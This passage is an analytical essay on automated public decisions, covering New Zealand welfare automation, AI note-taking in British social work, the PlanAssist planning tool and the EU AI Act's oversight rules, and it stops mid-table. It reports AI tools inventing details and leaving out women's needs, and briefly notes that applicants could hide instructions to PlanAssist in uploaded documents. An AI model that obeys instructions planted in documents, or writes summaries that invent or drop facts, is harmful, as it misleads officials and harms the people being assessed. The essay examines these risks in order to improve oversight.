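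From July 2023, the ministry had explicit authority to automate only a few matters, mainly the treatment of some child support payments. The New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* removed that limit. The ministry may now approve software to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the provisions the law covers. This includes social assistance programmes with no basis in legislation. The bill also requires the ministry's standard for automation to address bias, accuracy, transparency and human oversight, and requires the ministry to consult the Human Rights Commission as well as the Privacy Commissioner on the standard.

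The government's case for automation is strongest where software gives people money. Each winter, more than 900,000 people receive a heating supplement, the Winter Energy Payment, most of them without applying. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) estimates that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. It adds that automatic payment can spare people the stress and stigma of asking for help face to face. Ministers also argued that automation would reduce delays, errors and unnecessary debt, and free staff to help people find work.

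Part of the motive was financial. The Ministry of Social Development expects the wider package of automation and reviews to produce net savings of NZ$158 million over five years, according to its official disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). Only NZ$20.5 million of that comes from policies in this bill, all from a change to what happens when a recipient's child turns 18.

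The new power also covers decisions that take money away. People on many benefits must confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The software can continue the payment if they confirm online that nothing has changed, or suspend it if they don't respond by the deadline. A New Zealand Gazette notice of 1 July 2026 applies this to two benefits for people who care for children whose parents cannot look after them.

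If a recipient has reported no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years, staff must consider asking for more information before the benefit continues. But if a recipient does not reply to a letter, the software can suspend the benefit without anyone having to look at the file. In these cases, human review guards against overpayment but does not protect people who were ill or never saw the letter from losing their benefit.

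Recipients have some protections. The ministry normally has to give at least 20 working days' notice, people can reply online, by phone or by post, and staff can grant extensions. The law also makes exceptions for some people, such as long-term hospital patients. But to get an extension, recipients usually have to make contact in time, which some ill or distressed people cannot do.

### Discretion and human review

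New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development promised in *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes* that its proposed changes would not automate decisions involving discretion. But its Automated Decision-Making Standard, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), allows it to automate a discretionary decision once it has identified the legal risks and the responsible manager has dealt with or accepted them. The standard also covers algorithms that learn patterns from data, although the ministry says it favours simple rules.

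The ministry can also keep its promise by removing discretion from a decision before automating it. According to its impact statement, it was already automating some processes that relied on discretionary powers, such as the power to review or suspend a benefit. For several of these, the new law replaces "may" with "must". For example, if somebody on a health-related benefit doesn't provide an up-to-date medical certificate, the ministry must suspend the payment unless an exception or extension applies. The software then doesn't need to exercise judgement, because Parliament has already decided what happens in every case.

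The standard requires a human review for anyone who challenges an automated decision. Reviewers must have the power to correct the decision and to consider details the software did not. Formally, this gives them what Dutch officials lacked. However, the review happens only after the decision and only if the recipient asks for it, so someone whose payment is stopped may miss the rent before a reviewer decides.

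Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* (2026) reports that the public service union doubts there will be enough experienced staff to do this work, and that the ministry has lost hundreds of employees. It also reports that the ministry is taking automation out of some decisions, including certain emergency grants for food and dental care, to give people a larger role.

### Objections to the law

In a submission on an earlier welfare bill, the Privacy Commissioner (2025) had cited the Robodebt report and warned that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not expressly deal with the risks of automated decisions. Asked about the 2026 bill, the commissioner's office welcomed the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power. An official committee that advises on the design of legislation also raised the risks of a broad power, and the ministry says it strengthened oversight in response.

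Other objections concern how the law was made. CCS Disability Action complains in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) that there were no public submissions. It also reports the Human Rights Commission's warning that skipping the usual committee stage removed a chance to test the safeguards. The ministry did not consult Māori specifically, although they are overrepresented among benefit recipients. The ministry concedes in its impact statement that the proposals may not satisfy two principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown.

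Helen White, an opposition MP, objected that the ministry had blacked out much of the section on the problem the law was meant to solve. Most of the deletions are marked with the code for withholding legal advice. Robodebt is a good reason to want to read that advice, although the deletions do not show that the earlier automation was unlawful.

Even so, comparing the law to Robodebt can be misleading. New Zealand's software prompts people to check its information and refers the matter to staff if they say it is wrong. Unlike Robodebt, it does not invent an income for each fortnight, and Parliament has expressly authorised it. But under both systems, a person who fails to answer loses money without anyone having found that they did something wrong.

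### Thirty thousand wrongly suspended payments

The risk soon became real under a separate 2025 law that introduced annual reviews for an earlier group of benefits. In a review, the ministry found that it had wrongly suspended more than 30,000 payments, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*.

| Payment | Wrongly suspended | Largest sum owed to one person |
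|---|---|---|
| Winter Energy Payment for pensioners and veterans | 16,720 | NZ$468 |
| Main benefits | 2,460 | nearly NZ$3,000 |
| Extra help, such as with housing or disability costs | 11,990 | about NZ$2,800 |

The energy payments stopped because the law's drafters had failed to exempt them from the new process, and the software applied the law as written. A member of staff raised the problem on 30 April, and others kept raising it for three months, but they were told that the system was working as intended. Senior leaders did not hear about it until 13 August. The staff had not deferred to the computer, but their managers treated each complaint as an individual case and missed the pattern.

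The other suspensions happened because more people than expected reported a change in their circumstances, many of them by post, and staff could not process the replies in time. Recipients who had done everything asked of them still lost their payments. Automatic emails warning of suspension then prompted more people to contact the ministry, which added to the backlog.

Christopher Luxon, the prime minister, had told Parliament he was confident that the automated reviews had not wrongly cut off anyone's main benefit. *Another bungle over benefits*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that Louise Upston, the social development minister, first answered "No" when asked whether they had. Later in the same session, she said "Possibly" when asked whether the delays had led to any benefits being cut. The ministry has since apologised and paid the arrears, but the law does not allow it to pay compensation.

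The ministry could have set the system to keep paying people whose replies had arrived but had not yet been read. Some people would then have received too much for a few weeks and might have had to pay it back, which would be hard, particularly for those with no savings. But the ministry can cope with the effects of its own backlog more easily than someone waiting for NZ$3,000 can.

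## AI-written social work notes and the place of empathy

In New Zealand, software suspended people's payments while their replies had not been read. British social workers still visit people and hear their answers, but software increasingly writes the record of the visit. Colleagues, managers and judges who were not there may rely on that record.

Social workers who use AI tools to write notes report saving a lot of time, but some have found invented details in the notes. It is much harder to tell whether the tools weaken workers' reasoning or empathy, because the evidence is mostly professional opinion and inference.

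### From the visit to the decision

The social worker records the conversation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, often in the layout of the council's own forms. Some tools also make recommendations, according to *Transcribing trust*, a project page from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI. The worker is supposed to correct the text before copying it into the council's records.

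*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text-based work, so the appeal of these tools is obvious. A page by the advocacy group CARE, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the Ada Lovelace Institute's count of 85 local authorities using them in social care.

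A note can become part of a care assessment, which helps determine what support the council provides. It can also end up in court. In a lecture on the website of the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), the speaker said that documents in family cases often contain AI-generated text, some of it from social workers' transcription tools.

### What empathy does in a care decision

Empathy means understanding what another person is going through, and it can help a social worker discover problems that the person doesn't mention. In an invented example, a social worker asks an 84-year-old widow about meals, and she says she manages. But she grips the worktop as she crosses the kitchen, and the food in her fridge is out of date. A worker who senses her embarrassment might gently ask about shopping, which is not on the form, and learn that she has been afraid to go out since a fall.

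Empathy can also help the worker recognise an exception. The form may count anyone who can cook as needing no help with meals. The widow can cook, but since her husband died she has barely eaten because she cannot face sitting at the table alone. The worker still needs the discretion to act on this, which officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lacked.

If the widow feels that the worker is listening, she may say more and may find it easier to accept a decision she dislikes.

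Warm wording is not enough by itself. If a widow says she manages, a language model working from the transcript could write that she is a resilient lady who takes pride in her independence. That sounds kind, but it would hide her need for help. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a much worse case in the Australian state of Victoria, where a child-protection worker drafted documents with ChatGPT and the draft called a doll an "age-appropriate toy", although the doll had a sexual use. The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection.

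Empathy can mislead people too. Workers may sympathise more with someone who is articulate or reminds them of their mother. The Dutch officials who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew may well have thought they understood her life. An article from BASW, the British Association of Social Workers, objects to treating human feeling as a weakness and machines as more objective. The article draws on professional experience and values, but does not measure whether empathetic workers make better decisions.

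### Errors that workers found

The Ada Lovelace Institute's main evidence comes from 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in adult and children's services, and the rest with technical experts and managers who bought or evaluated the tools. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, the research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025.

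Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings in a webinar by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, transcribed as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* One AI-written note recorded signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Others contained the wrong names. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

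Some notes covered the weather or the family's pets when the important point was that a child was distressed by her parents' arguments. Such a note could mislead the next reader about what was happening at home even if every sentence in it was true.

The worker who found the false report of suicidal thoughts removed it before it reached the council's system. But interviewees checked their notes in very different ways. Some read the text line by line and saved no time, while others spent about two minutes looking for glaring mistakes. An hour's conversation runs to thousands of words, so a two-minute check can only compare the note with the worker's memory of the visit.

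No interviewee said that errors were getting through in their own work, though some had seen possible errors in colleagues' notes. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, or they may have overestimated how many errors they catch. Interviews cannot show which is true or how common the errors are. Bruff said that councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save, partly because councils bought them to cope with a shortage of staff and money.

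Missing information is probably harder to catch than invented information, for the same reason radiologists missed cancers the software had left unmarked. A worker can see a false sentence and question it, but has to remember what was left out. Tests of similar tools in medicine suggest this matters. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for family doctors and found that all six left out words or details. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that other studies found that omissions were the most common error.

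Notes written by people also have gaps. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same hospital appointment. The AI notes scored 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, against 3.94 for the clinicians' notes, but scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

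A recording could settle a dispute about what someone said, if it still exists. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) quotes a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. She also says some tools use a language model to fill gaps where the sound is poor, which makes invented text more likely. If a mother tells a family court that she never spoke of suicide, the judge may have only her word against the note. Lefley adds that a parent could also deny something they did say, knowing that nobody can check.

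A judge who believes a false note in these circumstances is not showing automation bias, because the evidence against it no longer exists and the social worker was the last person who could have caught the mistake.

### The same person as a man and as a woman

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found a kind of omission that even a careful worker would struggle to notice. He took short descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at a London council had written between 2010 and 2020, and used Meta's Llama 3 model to produce a copy of each with only the person's gender changed. He left out texts where this would not make sense, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

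This gave him 617 matched pairs. Four models then summarised both versions of each text at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two older ones for comparison, BART and T5. Since the paired texts differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Gemma showed the most.

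| Uses in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

Men's summaries contained about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms. Those gaps are modest, but some pairs of summaries differed a great deal. In one pair, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but reduced the woman's identical illnesses to health complications after a fall. In another, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but when the same person was presented as a woman, it described her as independent despite her limitations.

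Rickman also searched the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original text. He found only 18 invented terms across all four models, so Gemma's differences came mainly from leaving out women's problems. This low rate is reassuring, but the originals were clean written texts of no more than 500 words, and a recording of a family talking over a television is much harder to summarise.

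A social worker who checked the woman's summary might find nothing false in it. The bias is visible only when her summary is compared with that of an otherwise identical man, which no worker sees. Checking notes one at a time is therefore poor protection against this kind of error, and a council would have to test the model on matched cases, as Rickman did.

Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. He reasonably argues that they could, because managers use records to judge how urgently someone needs help, and he doubts that meeting the person would fully correct a wrong first impression. He also did not compare the models with human writers, who may play down women's needs too.

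Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* points out that it is also unclear which models councils use. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports Google's response that Gemma had since reached its third generation. The results are better evidence that models differ, and that buyers should test them, than that any particular council's notes are biased today.

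### Time saved and attention gained

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that his staff had been working nine unpaid hours a week and spending a third of their time on administration. The council tried a transcription tool called Magic Notes in its adult protection team, where he says it saved up to nine hours a week. Staff reported less stress and said they were catching up with their records for the first time in a long while.

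They also said they could pay more attention to the people they were talking to. Before, a supervisor and a social worker kept stopping to write down what they had agreed, and some staff estimated that this took up 30% to 40% of complex meetings.

The council, not the vendor, ran this pilot, but the council had chosen the product and had an interest in its success. Morgan mentioned no comparison group. The council has since trained 1,100 staff, who can choose whether to use the tool. About 300 use it regularly, probably those who find it most helpful. Morgan plans to repeat the council's original study of how staff spend their time, which should give better evidence.

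Scottish Legal News' *England* reports a larger estimate from a case study by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. It says Justice Transcribe, a tool for probation officers, could save 450,000 staff hours a year. The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service developed the tool, so if the estimate relies on their figures, it needs the same caution as a commercial vendor's.

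The Ada Lovelace interviews are more independent and broadly support the claim that the tools save time. Some social workers halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. One used the extra time to message children about ordinary things, such as their day at school. Families will benefit less where managers respond by giving each worker more cases, which Morgan said some other areas had done.

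### Whether people feel heard

To test how people react to the tools, Meers and colleagues randomly gave 1,127 carers in England one of three versions of a story about a care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, software wrote the summary, but only one said the social worker had checked it.

Meers told the webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every question when the story mentioned no check. With a check, the carers rated the software version higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether it gathered enough information for a fair decision. But they rated it lower on privacy and on treating the person as a person, not just a case.

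This is direct evidence about perceived empathy, but the carers were judging a visit they had only read about. Someone in a real visit might feel more respected by a social worker who looks at them instead of a laptop. In the medical study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation*, patient satisfaction did not change when clinicians used the software. Ratings for listening rose slightly for the clinicians who used it most, but the rise was not significant.

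Recording can do harm. Social workers told researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute that being recorded made some children uncomfortable because it reminded them of police interviews. Other social workers said they would not record a person with paranoia. An average rating could easily hide the effect on these people, who may most need the worker's empathy.

### Whether writing is part of the judgement

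Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist inside. Social workers have long had help with typing, and few people would say it damaged their judgement. The comparison works well for a plain transcript but less well for a summary. A worker who dictates a note has already decided what matters and how the facts fit together, while a summarising tool makes a first selection before the worker has had to decide.

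An Open University course for social work students teaches that writing involves choosing which points to emphasise and evaluating them. In Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla* ("Expert on AI in social care"), the Finnish lecturer Katri Ylönen points out that software records what people say but misses visible signs of illness or distress. The worker would have to describe these aloud during the visit, and often cannot, because many interpretations form only afterwards.

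In the widow's case, the worker might connect the out-of-date food with her grip on the worktop while writing the note that evening, and realise that she is no longer safe alone. A finished draft stating that she manages her own meals gives the worker less reason to think about the kitchen again. A worker who has already seen the connection can add it in a few seconds, so the draft does the most damage when the worker has not yet seen it.

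A social worker with a large backlog may not write up a visit to a widow until a week later, when the details have faded. An AI draft written soon after the visit could preserve more of what she said and leave the worker time to discuss her with a supervisor. Workers also think about their cases while driving home or talking to colleagues, and checking a draft line by line can be a form of reasoning too.

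The argument that writing helps social workers think rests on professional testimony and plausible inference. None of the studies described here compared the judgements of workers who wrote a note with those of workers who edited an AI-written one. The colonoscopy research on deskilling concerns a very different skill, and its findings are mixed.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have social workers interview an actor playing the widow, then randomly assign them to write the note or edit the software's draft. They could then ask each worker what help she needs and why, and count how many mention the fridge. Only some of the workers assigned to write the note should take notes during the interview, because a worker who keeps looking down might miss her reaching for the worktop.

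## Planning applications assessed by PlanAssist in England

Planning officers in England are testing PlanAssist, an AI tool that assesses applications to extend or alter homes. PlanAssist drafts a report on each one, recommending whether to approve it and giving reasons. An officer then edits the report and decides. Social workers, by comparison, mostly use AI to record what people have told them.

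PlanAssist's developers report that it cuts officers' assessment time by up to 58%, and that officers approve more than 70% of its reports unchanged. This approval rate could result from accurate reports or from careless checking by officers.

### How an officer decides

A householder application is a request to the council for permission to change a home, for example by converting the loft or adding a conservatory. The officer first checks that the form is complete and the drawings are consistent with each other, then looks for constraints on the site. For example, the house may be in a conservation area, where new building should preserve the area's character, or a preservation order may protect a tree in the garden.

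The officer then compares the proposal with national policy, the council's local plan and sometimes a neighbourhood plan. According to *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026), officers must also check for problems such as overshadowing and parking, and consider any complaints. Neighbours normally have 21 days to comment. Officers often visit the site because the drawings may not show, for example, that the garden next door is two metres lower, which would make the extension loom over it.

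The officer must by law follow the council's adopted plans unless other relevant considerations justify a different decision. Light, privacy and appearance are relevant, but the effect on the price of the house next door is not. If a council's guidance limits rear extensions to three metres, an officer might still approve a four-metre one beside a blank wall, and refuse a three-metre one that would box in a neighbour's only kitchen window. The architecture firm Urbanist Architecture points out in *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) that identical designs can have very different effects in different settings.

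### What PlanAssist does

Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Faculty, the British AI company where Maltby and Leow work, are developing PlanAssist with the government. It runs on Google's Gemini model and was previously called Augmented Planning Decisions.

PlanAssist first checks whether the applicant has supplied the right documents and drawings, according to *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %* ("58% less time and more than 70%"), a Spanish news report by OKDiario. It then looks for constraints such as protected trees, finds the relevant policies and assesses whether the proposal complies with them. It also summarises comments from neighbours and from bodies the council has consulted. Finally, it drafts the officer's report, with reasons and proposed conditions, and recommends approval, approval with conditions or refusal.

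Officers can click on each part of the analysis to see the information behind it, and they can amend or overrule the recommendation. In the Google DeepMind post *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, Larter and Thacker (2026) say that officers "review every line the tool generates". Officers are supposed to do this, but it would be useful to know how often they manage to.

The housing ministry presents PlanAssist as a way to remove administrative work. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a post on the ministry's blog, says that the officer will still balance competing considerations and apply knowledge of the area. But a draft that calls the loss of light "acceptable" already contains a judgement about that balance, and the officer starts from that judgement, like a social worker editing a finished note.

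Some mistakes would be hard to spot in a well-written draft. Urbanist Architecture gives the example of an applicant who removes an upstairs window from a revised design. If the tool keeps using the old drawing, it will assess overlooking from a window that is no longer in the design. An applicant could also hide instructions to the tool in an uploaded document. This risk was smaller in the earlier cases, where the person affected did not usually write the material the software read.

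### From three councils to fifteen

Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began testing the prototype in May 2026. The ministry wanted to try it in both urban and rural areas and with different computer systems. It is paying for the work through an £8.2 million contract, according to the government press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026).

The government has good reasons to want faster decisions. Councils in England receive around 350,000 planning applications a year, and nearly 70% are from householders. The president of the Royal Institute of British Architects told the ministry that planning backlogs had caused significant delays for 80% of architecture practices in the institute's research, and that more than 10% had abandoned projects. Faster handling of householder applications, such as those for loft conversions, could give officers more time to work on new housing.

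In June, the ministry said it would decide at the end of the summer whether the evidence justified a longer test. Google's *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision* described the results at that stage as "early and experimental". On 30 October the government announced that 12 more councils would join, including Westminster, Newcastle, Bristol and largely rural Cumberland. They will start in three groups during a 12-month test on live applications. If the tests go well, the government intends to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, though councils will not have to use it.

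The main evidence for the expansion is the time saved. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that householder assessment times fell by "up to 58%". OKDiario points out that Google DeepMind also describes 58% as the average, which is a much stronger claim, because "up to 58%" could describe the best council or the easiest group of cases.

OKDiario reports that neither the government nor Google DeepMind has published the number of applications behind the figure, how they measured the saving or how many errors the tool made. It also found no published independent evaluation. Without these details, it is impossible to say how far the result would apply to an ordinary council.

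The government hopes to cut the average time for a householder decision from eight weeks to four, but the 58% saving applies to officers' working time, not the applicant's wait. If an officer spends five hours assessing an extension, the saving frees 2.9 hours. The applicant may wait much less if the application spent most of the eight weeks in the officer's queue, but hardly less if the delay came from missing drawings or a consultee's late reply. The 21 days neighbours have to comment also take up three of the four weeks in the target.

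The 2.9 hours saved could come from time spent searching for old records, such as a 1987 planning condition, or from time spent studying the drawings and reading the letters. Officers lose nothing useful by skipping the search. But if they no longer study the drawings or read the letters, they know less about the case when the draft arrives and are less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

This conflict will grow if the tool gets faster. The ministry's long-term goal is near-instant processing of routine applications, but it also promises that a human officer will always be involved, and an officer needs time to visit a garden or read three letters. The ministry could do both if "processing" means only the tool's share of the work, but the family's wait would still depend on the officer.

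### What an unchanged report can mean

Officers might approve a report unchanged because they checked it and found it right, because they only skimmed it, or because they noticed a weak argument and decided it wasn't worth rewriting. OKDiario rightly warns that the figure reflects only what officers accepted, so it is not an accuracy rate.

The table shows three invented groups of officers. Each group receives 1,000 drafts and approves 700 of them unchanged. A serious error here is one that could change the decision or its conditions.

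| | Accurate tool, careful officers | Weaker tool, careful officers | Weaker tool, deferential officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Serious errors that officers correct | 20 | 190 | 20 |
| Sound drafts that officers reword | 280 | 110 | 280 |
| Drafts approved unchanged | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Serious errors left in final reports | 0 | 10 | 180 |

The third group leaves 180 serious errors uncorrected, yet its headline figure is the same as the first group's. Its officers also reword 280 sound drafts, and correcting the tool's English may make them feel they have reviewed the report thoroughly.

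The share of unchanged reports also differs from the agreement rate, because an officer can rewrite two paragraphs and still keep the tool's recommendation. Officers therefore probably followed its recommendations in more than 70% of cases. A rate that high would not be alarming in itself, since Google DeepMind says householder applications are usually simple to approve.

As with the Home Office's immigration tool, experienced officers could assess a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output, to measure its accuracy separately from officers' deference to it. Comparing their findings with the drafts and final reports would show how many errors PlanAssist made and how many the original officers corrected. At least two officers should assess each application, because good officers can disagree about whether an extension is too bulky. A draft should count as wrong only if it falls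 outside the range of reasonable answers.

PlanAssist already logs its own steps, and it would also help if councils recorded whether the officer opened the drawings and letters, how long the review took, and whether each edit changed the substance or only the wording. Approving a report in three minutes without opening an objection is not necessarily a mistake, but a council should want to know if this happens every day. Planted errors could test more directly whether officers are paying attention.

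Because the 12 councils in the new test will not all start at once, the ministry could also compare refusals, conditions and requests for revised drawings in councils that already have PlanAssist with those in councils still waiting for it. This would work best if the ministry chose the order of the three groups at random. Otherwise the most enthusiastic councils might go first, and they may differ from the others in other ways.

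Appeals are a poor substitute for these checks. An applicant can appeal against a refusal, so an inspector might find the mistake if PlanAssist wrongly recommended refusal. A neighbour cannot appeal against an approval and can only ask a court to review whether it was lawful. If PlanAssist wrongly recommended approval, the extension would probably go up and the mistake would never appear in the figures.

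### Summaries of objections

Summarising comments may save a lot of time when thousands of people respond. Researchers at the University of Liverpool developed PlanAI, a separate tool that summarises responses to planning policy consultations. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves Cambridge and the surrounding district, tested it on three live consultations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes*.

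MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the first trial cut the time needed to analyse responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five other planning authorities, including Hull and Milton Keynes, then tried the tool and saved around 90% of the time. Nobody can read thousands of pages in 16 minutes, so the 16-minute figure cannot include a full check of the summaries against the originals. The ministry says in MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) that it wants to save time without compromising the quality of the analysis, but the time savings alone cannot show that quality was maintained.

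A summary is fairly safe when officers want to know which concerns are common. If 400 people complain about traffic and the tool misses five of them, the council still learns that traffic is a problem. But if one farmer writes that a proposed housing site floods every winter, that response may matter more than the 400 about traffic. Objections to a house extension are usually more like the farmer's, because there are few of them and each writer knows something different about the site.

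Maltby and Leow point out that officers are also receiving more objections, partly because people now write them with AI tools. Urbanist Architecture worries that summaries could favour polished wording and overlook valid but badly expressed concerns. Objections from neighbours who struggle to write could then get less attention than those from neighbours who use a chatbot to quote the local plan.

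In a hypothetical case, a couple apply to build a single-storey extension behind their semi-detached house. Their neighbour, Mrs Hale, sends three handwritten pages, mostly about parking, dust and the value of her home. Halfway down the second page, she mentions that her adult son cannot leave his bed and spends every day in the back room, where the extension would darken the only window.

The tool summarises her letter as an objection about loss of light, parking, construction disturbance and property value. All of this is accurate. The extension passes the council's usual daylight test, so the draft recommends approval, and the officer signs it unchanged.

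The son's situation might not have changed the decision. Buildings usually outlast the people who live beside them, so officers tend to give personal circumstances little weight. But these circumstances can be relevant, and councils have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect disabled people. An officer who had read that sentence might have asked to see the back room, then suggested a shorter extension or a lower roof. Without it, the officer had no particular reason to visit Mrs Hale.

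PlanAssist's citations would not have exposed the problem, because an officer can use them to check what the tool has written but not to find facts it has left out.

Planning reports are public, and Urbanist Architecture warns that medical details could end up in one by mistake. The tool's developers might reasonably instruct it to leave such details out of the report, but it should still include them in the private summary because the officer needs to see them. For a small application, officers could also read the letters themselves, since three letters might take ten minutes.

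### Decisions without a committee

Mrs Hale might once have had another chance to explain. Officers already decided most householder applications, but a local councillor could often ask a planning committee of elected councillors to decide a disputed one (a "call-in"). At many councils, objectors could then speak at the committee meeting.

The National Scheme of Delegation, in force since 31 October 2026, sets rules for which applications officers must decide, including householder applications, and which can go to committee. The government wants quicker decisions on small projects such as larger extensions and loft conversions, and presents the change as part of its effort to build 1.5 million homes. It delayed the reforms by a month and promised to review them within two years, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*.

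The Local Government Association, which represents councils, argues that limiting call-ins could erode the democratic role of planning committees. It says a single national scheme is unlikely to suit every area, and wants councils to choose their own arrangements. In WiredGov's *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact*, Carl Cashman, who chairs one of the association's committees, says councillors fear the change will weaken their say in how their areas develop. The association wants the rules reviewed in 2027 instead of 2028.

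The government's case is strong for most loft conversions. A committee can add weeks to an application that nobody seriously disputes, and councillors are not necessarily better than officers at judging the effect of an extension. They also rely on the officer's report, so an omission in the draft could mislead them too. But a neighbour could tell a committee something the report had missed, whereas Mrs Hale now depends much more on the officer reading her letter.

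An earlier review would also make it easier to separate the effects of PlanAssist from those of the new rules. This would be hard in a 2028 review, because the new tool may be available to every council by the end of 2027.

The reforms also rely on councils having enough experienced officers. The government says its programmes have recruited 420 planners, but Urbanist Architecture points out that this figure does not account for planners who have left. Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of plant operators also applies to recruits who have only ever edited PlanAssist's drafts.

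### The Planning Inspectorate's guidance

The Planning Inspectorate, which handles appeals against councils' decisions, has published guidance on AI in the evidence it receives. People who submit AI-assisted material remain responsible for its accuracy and appropriateness. Graham Stallwood, the Inspectorate's interim chief executive, said in the government's June press release that the guidance supports human control and oversight, which he called a "golden rule" for AI use.

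If a council refuses an extension and the applicant appeals, the council cannot blame PlanAssist for a false statement in its evidence. An applicant likewise cannot blame a chatbot for inventing a planning policy. This rule makes a named party answer for each claim, so both sides have a reason to check their material before they send it.

But as Urbanist Architecture notes, the guidance covers submissions to the Inspectorate, not the software that councils use to assess applications. It does not specify how much of a file an officer should read before approving a draft, and an approval that nobody challenges never reaches an inspector. The council must still make a lawful decision, and if an officer signs drafts without considering them, the council could face a claim that it unlawfully surrendered its discretion.

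## Laws that require human oversight

An English council could lose in court under legal rules much older than AI if its officers sign PlanAssist's drafts without considering them. Newer laws deal with decision aids directly. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, and data protection law gives people rights when software makes an important decision about them without real human involvement.

Most of these laws require a person who can overrule the software. Few require evidence that the person catches its mistakes.

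### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 covers the provider. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to:

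- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The provider must help people stay aware of automation bias but does not have to show that they resist it. Awareness is weak protection. When Skitka explained the two kinds of error to students, only one kind became less common. Wrong advice also misled many of the doctors in Pakistan despite their training.

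Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them.

This division leaves a gap over workload. A provider can build a good override button but cannot stop a benefits office from giving each official 60 files a morning. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the files, but the Act does not specify how much, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

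Regulators will also find it hard to tell whether an office complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has settled when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. An inspector can easily check that staff attended a course on automation bias, but would need to give them a test containing known errors to find out whether they correct the system's mistakes.

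Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The deployer cannot act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students working together made as many errors as students working alone. Two people who check separately may do better, provided neither assumes that the other will catch mistakes.

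### Which public decisions are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the entry on public services, which covers systems that authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also covers uses in education, employment, policing and the courts, but not planning permission. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* refers to four more listed uses in those areas.

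The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of how it would classify particular tools.

| What the tool does | Classification |
|---|---|
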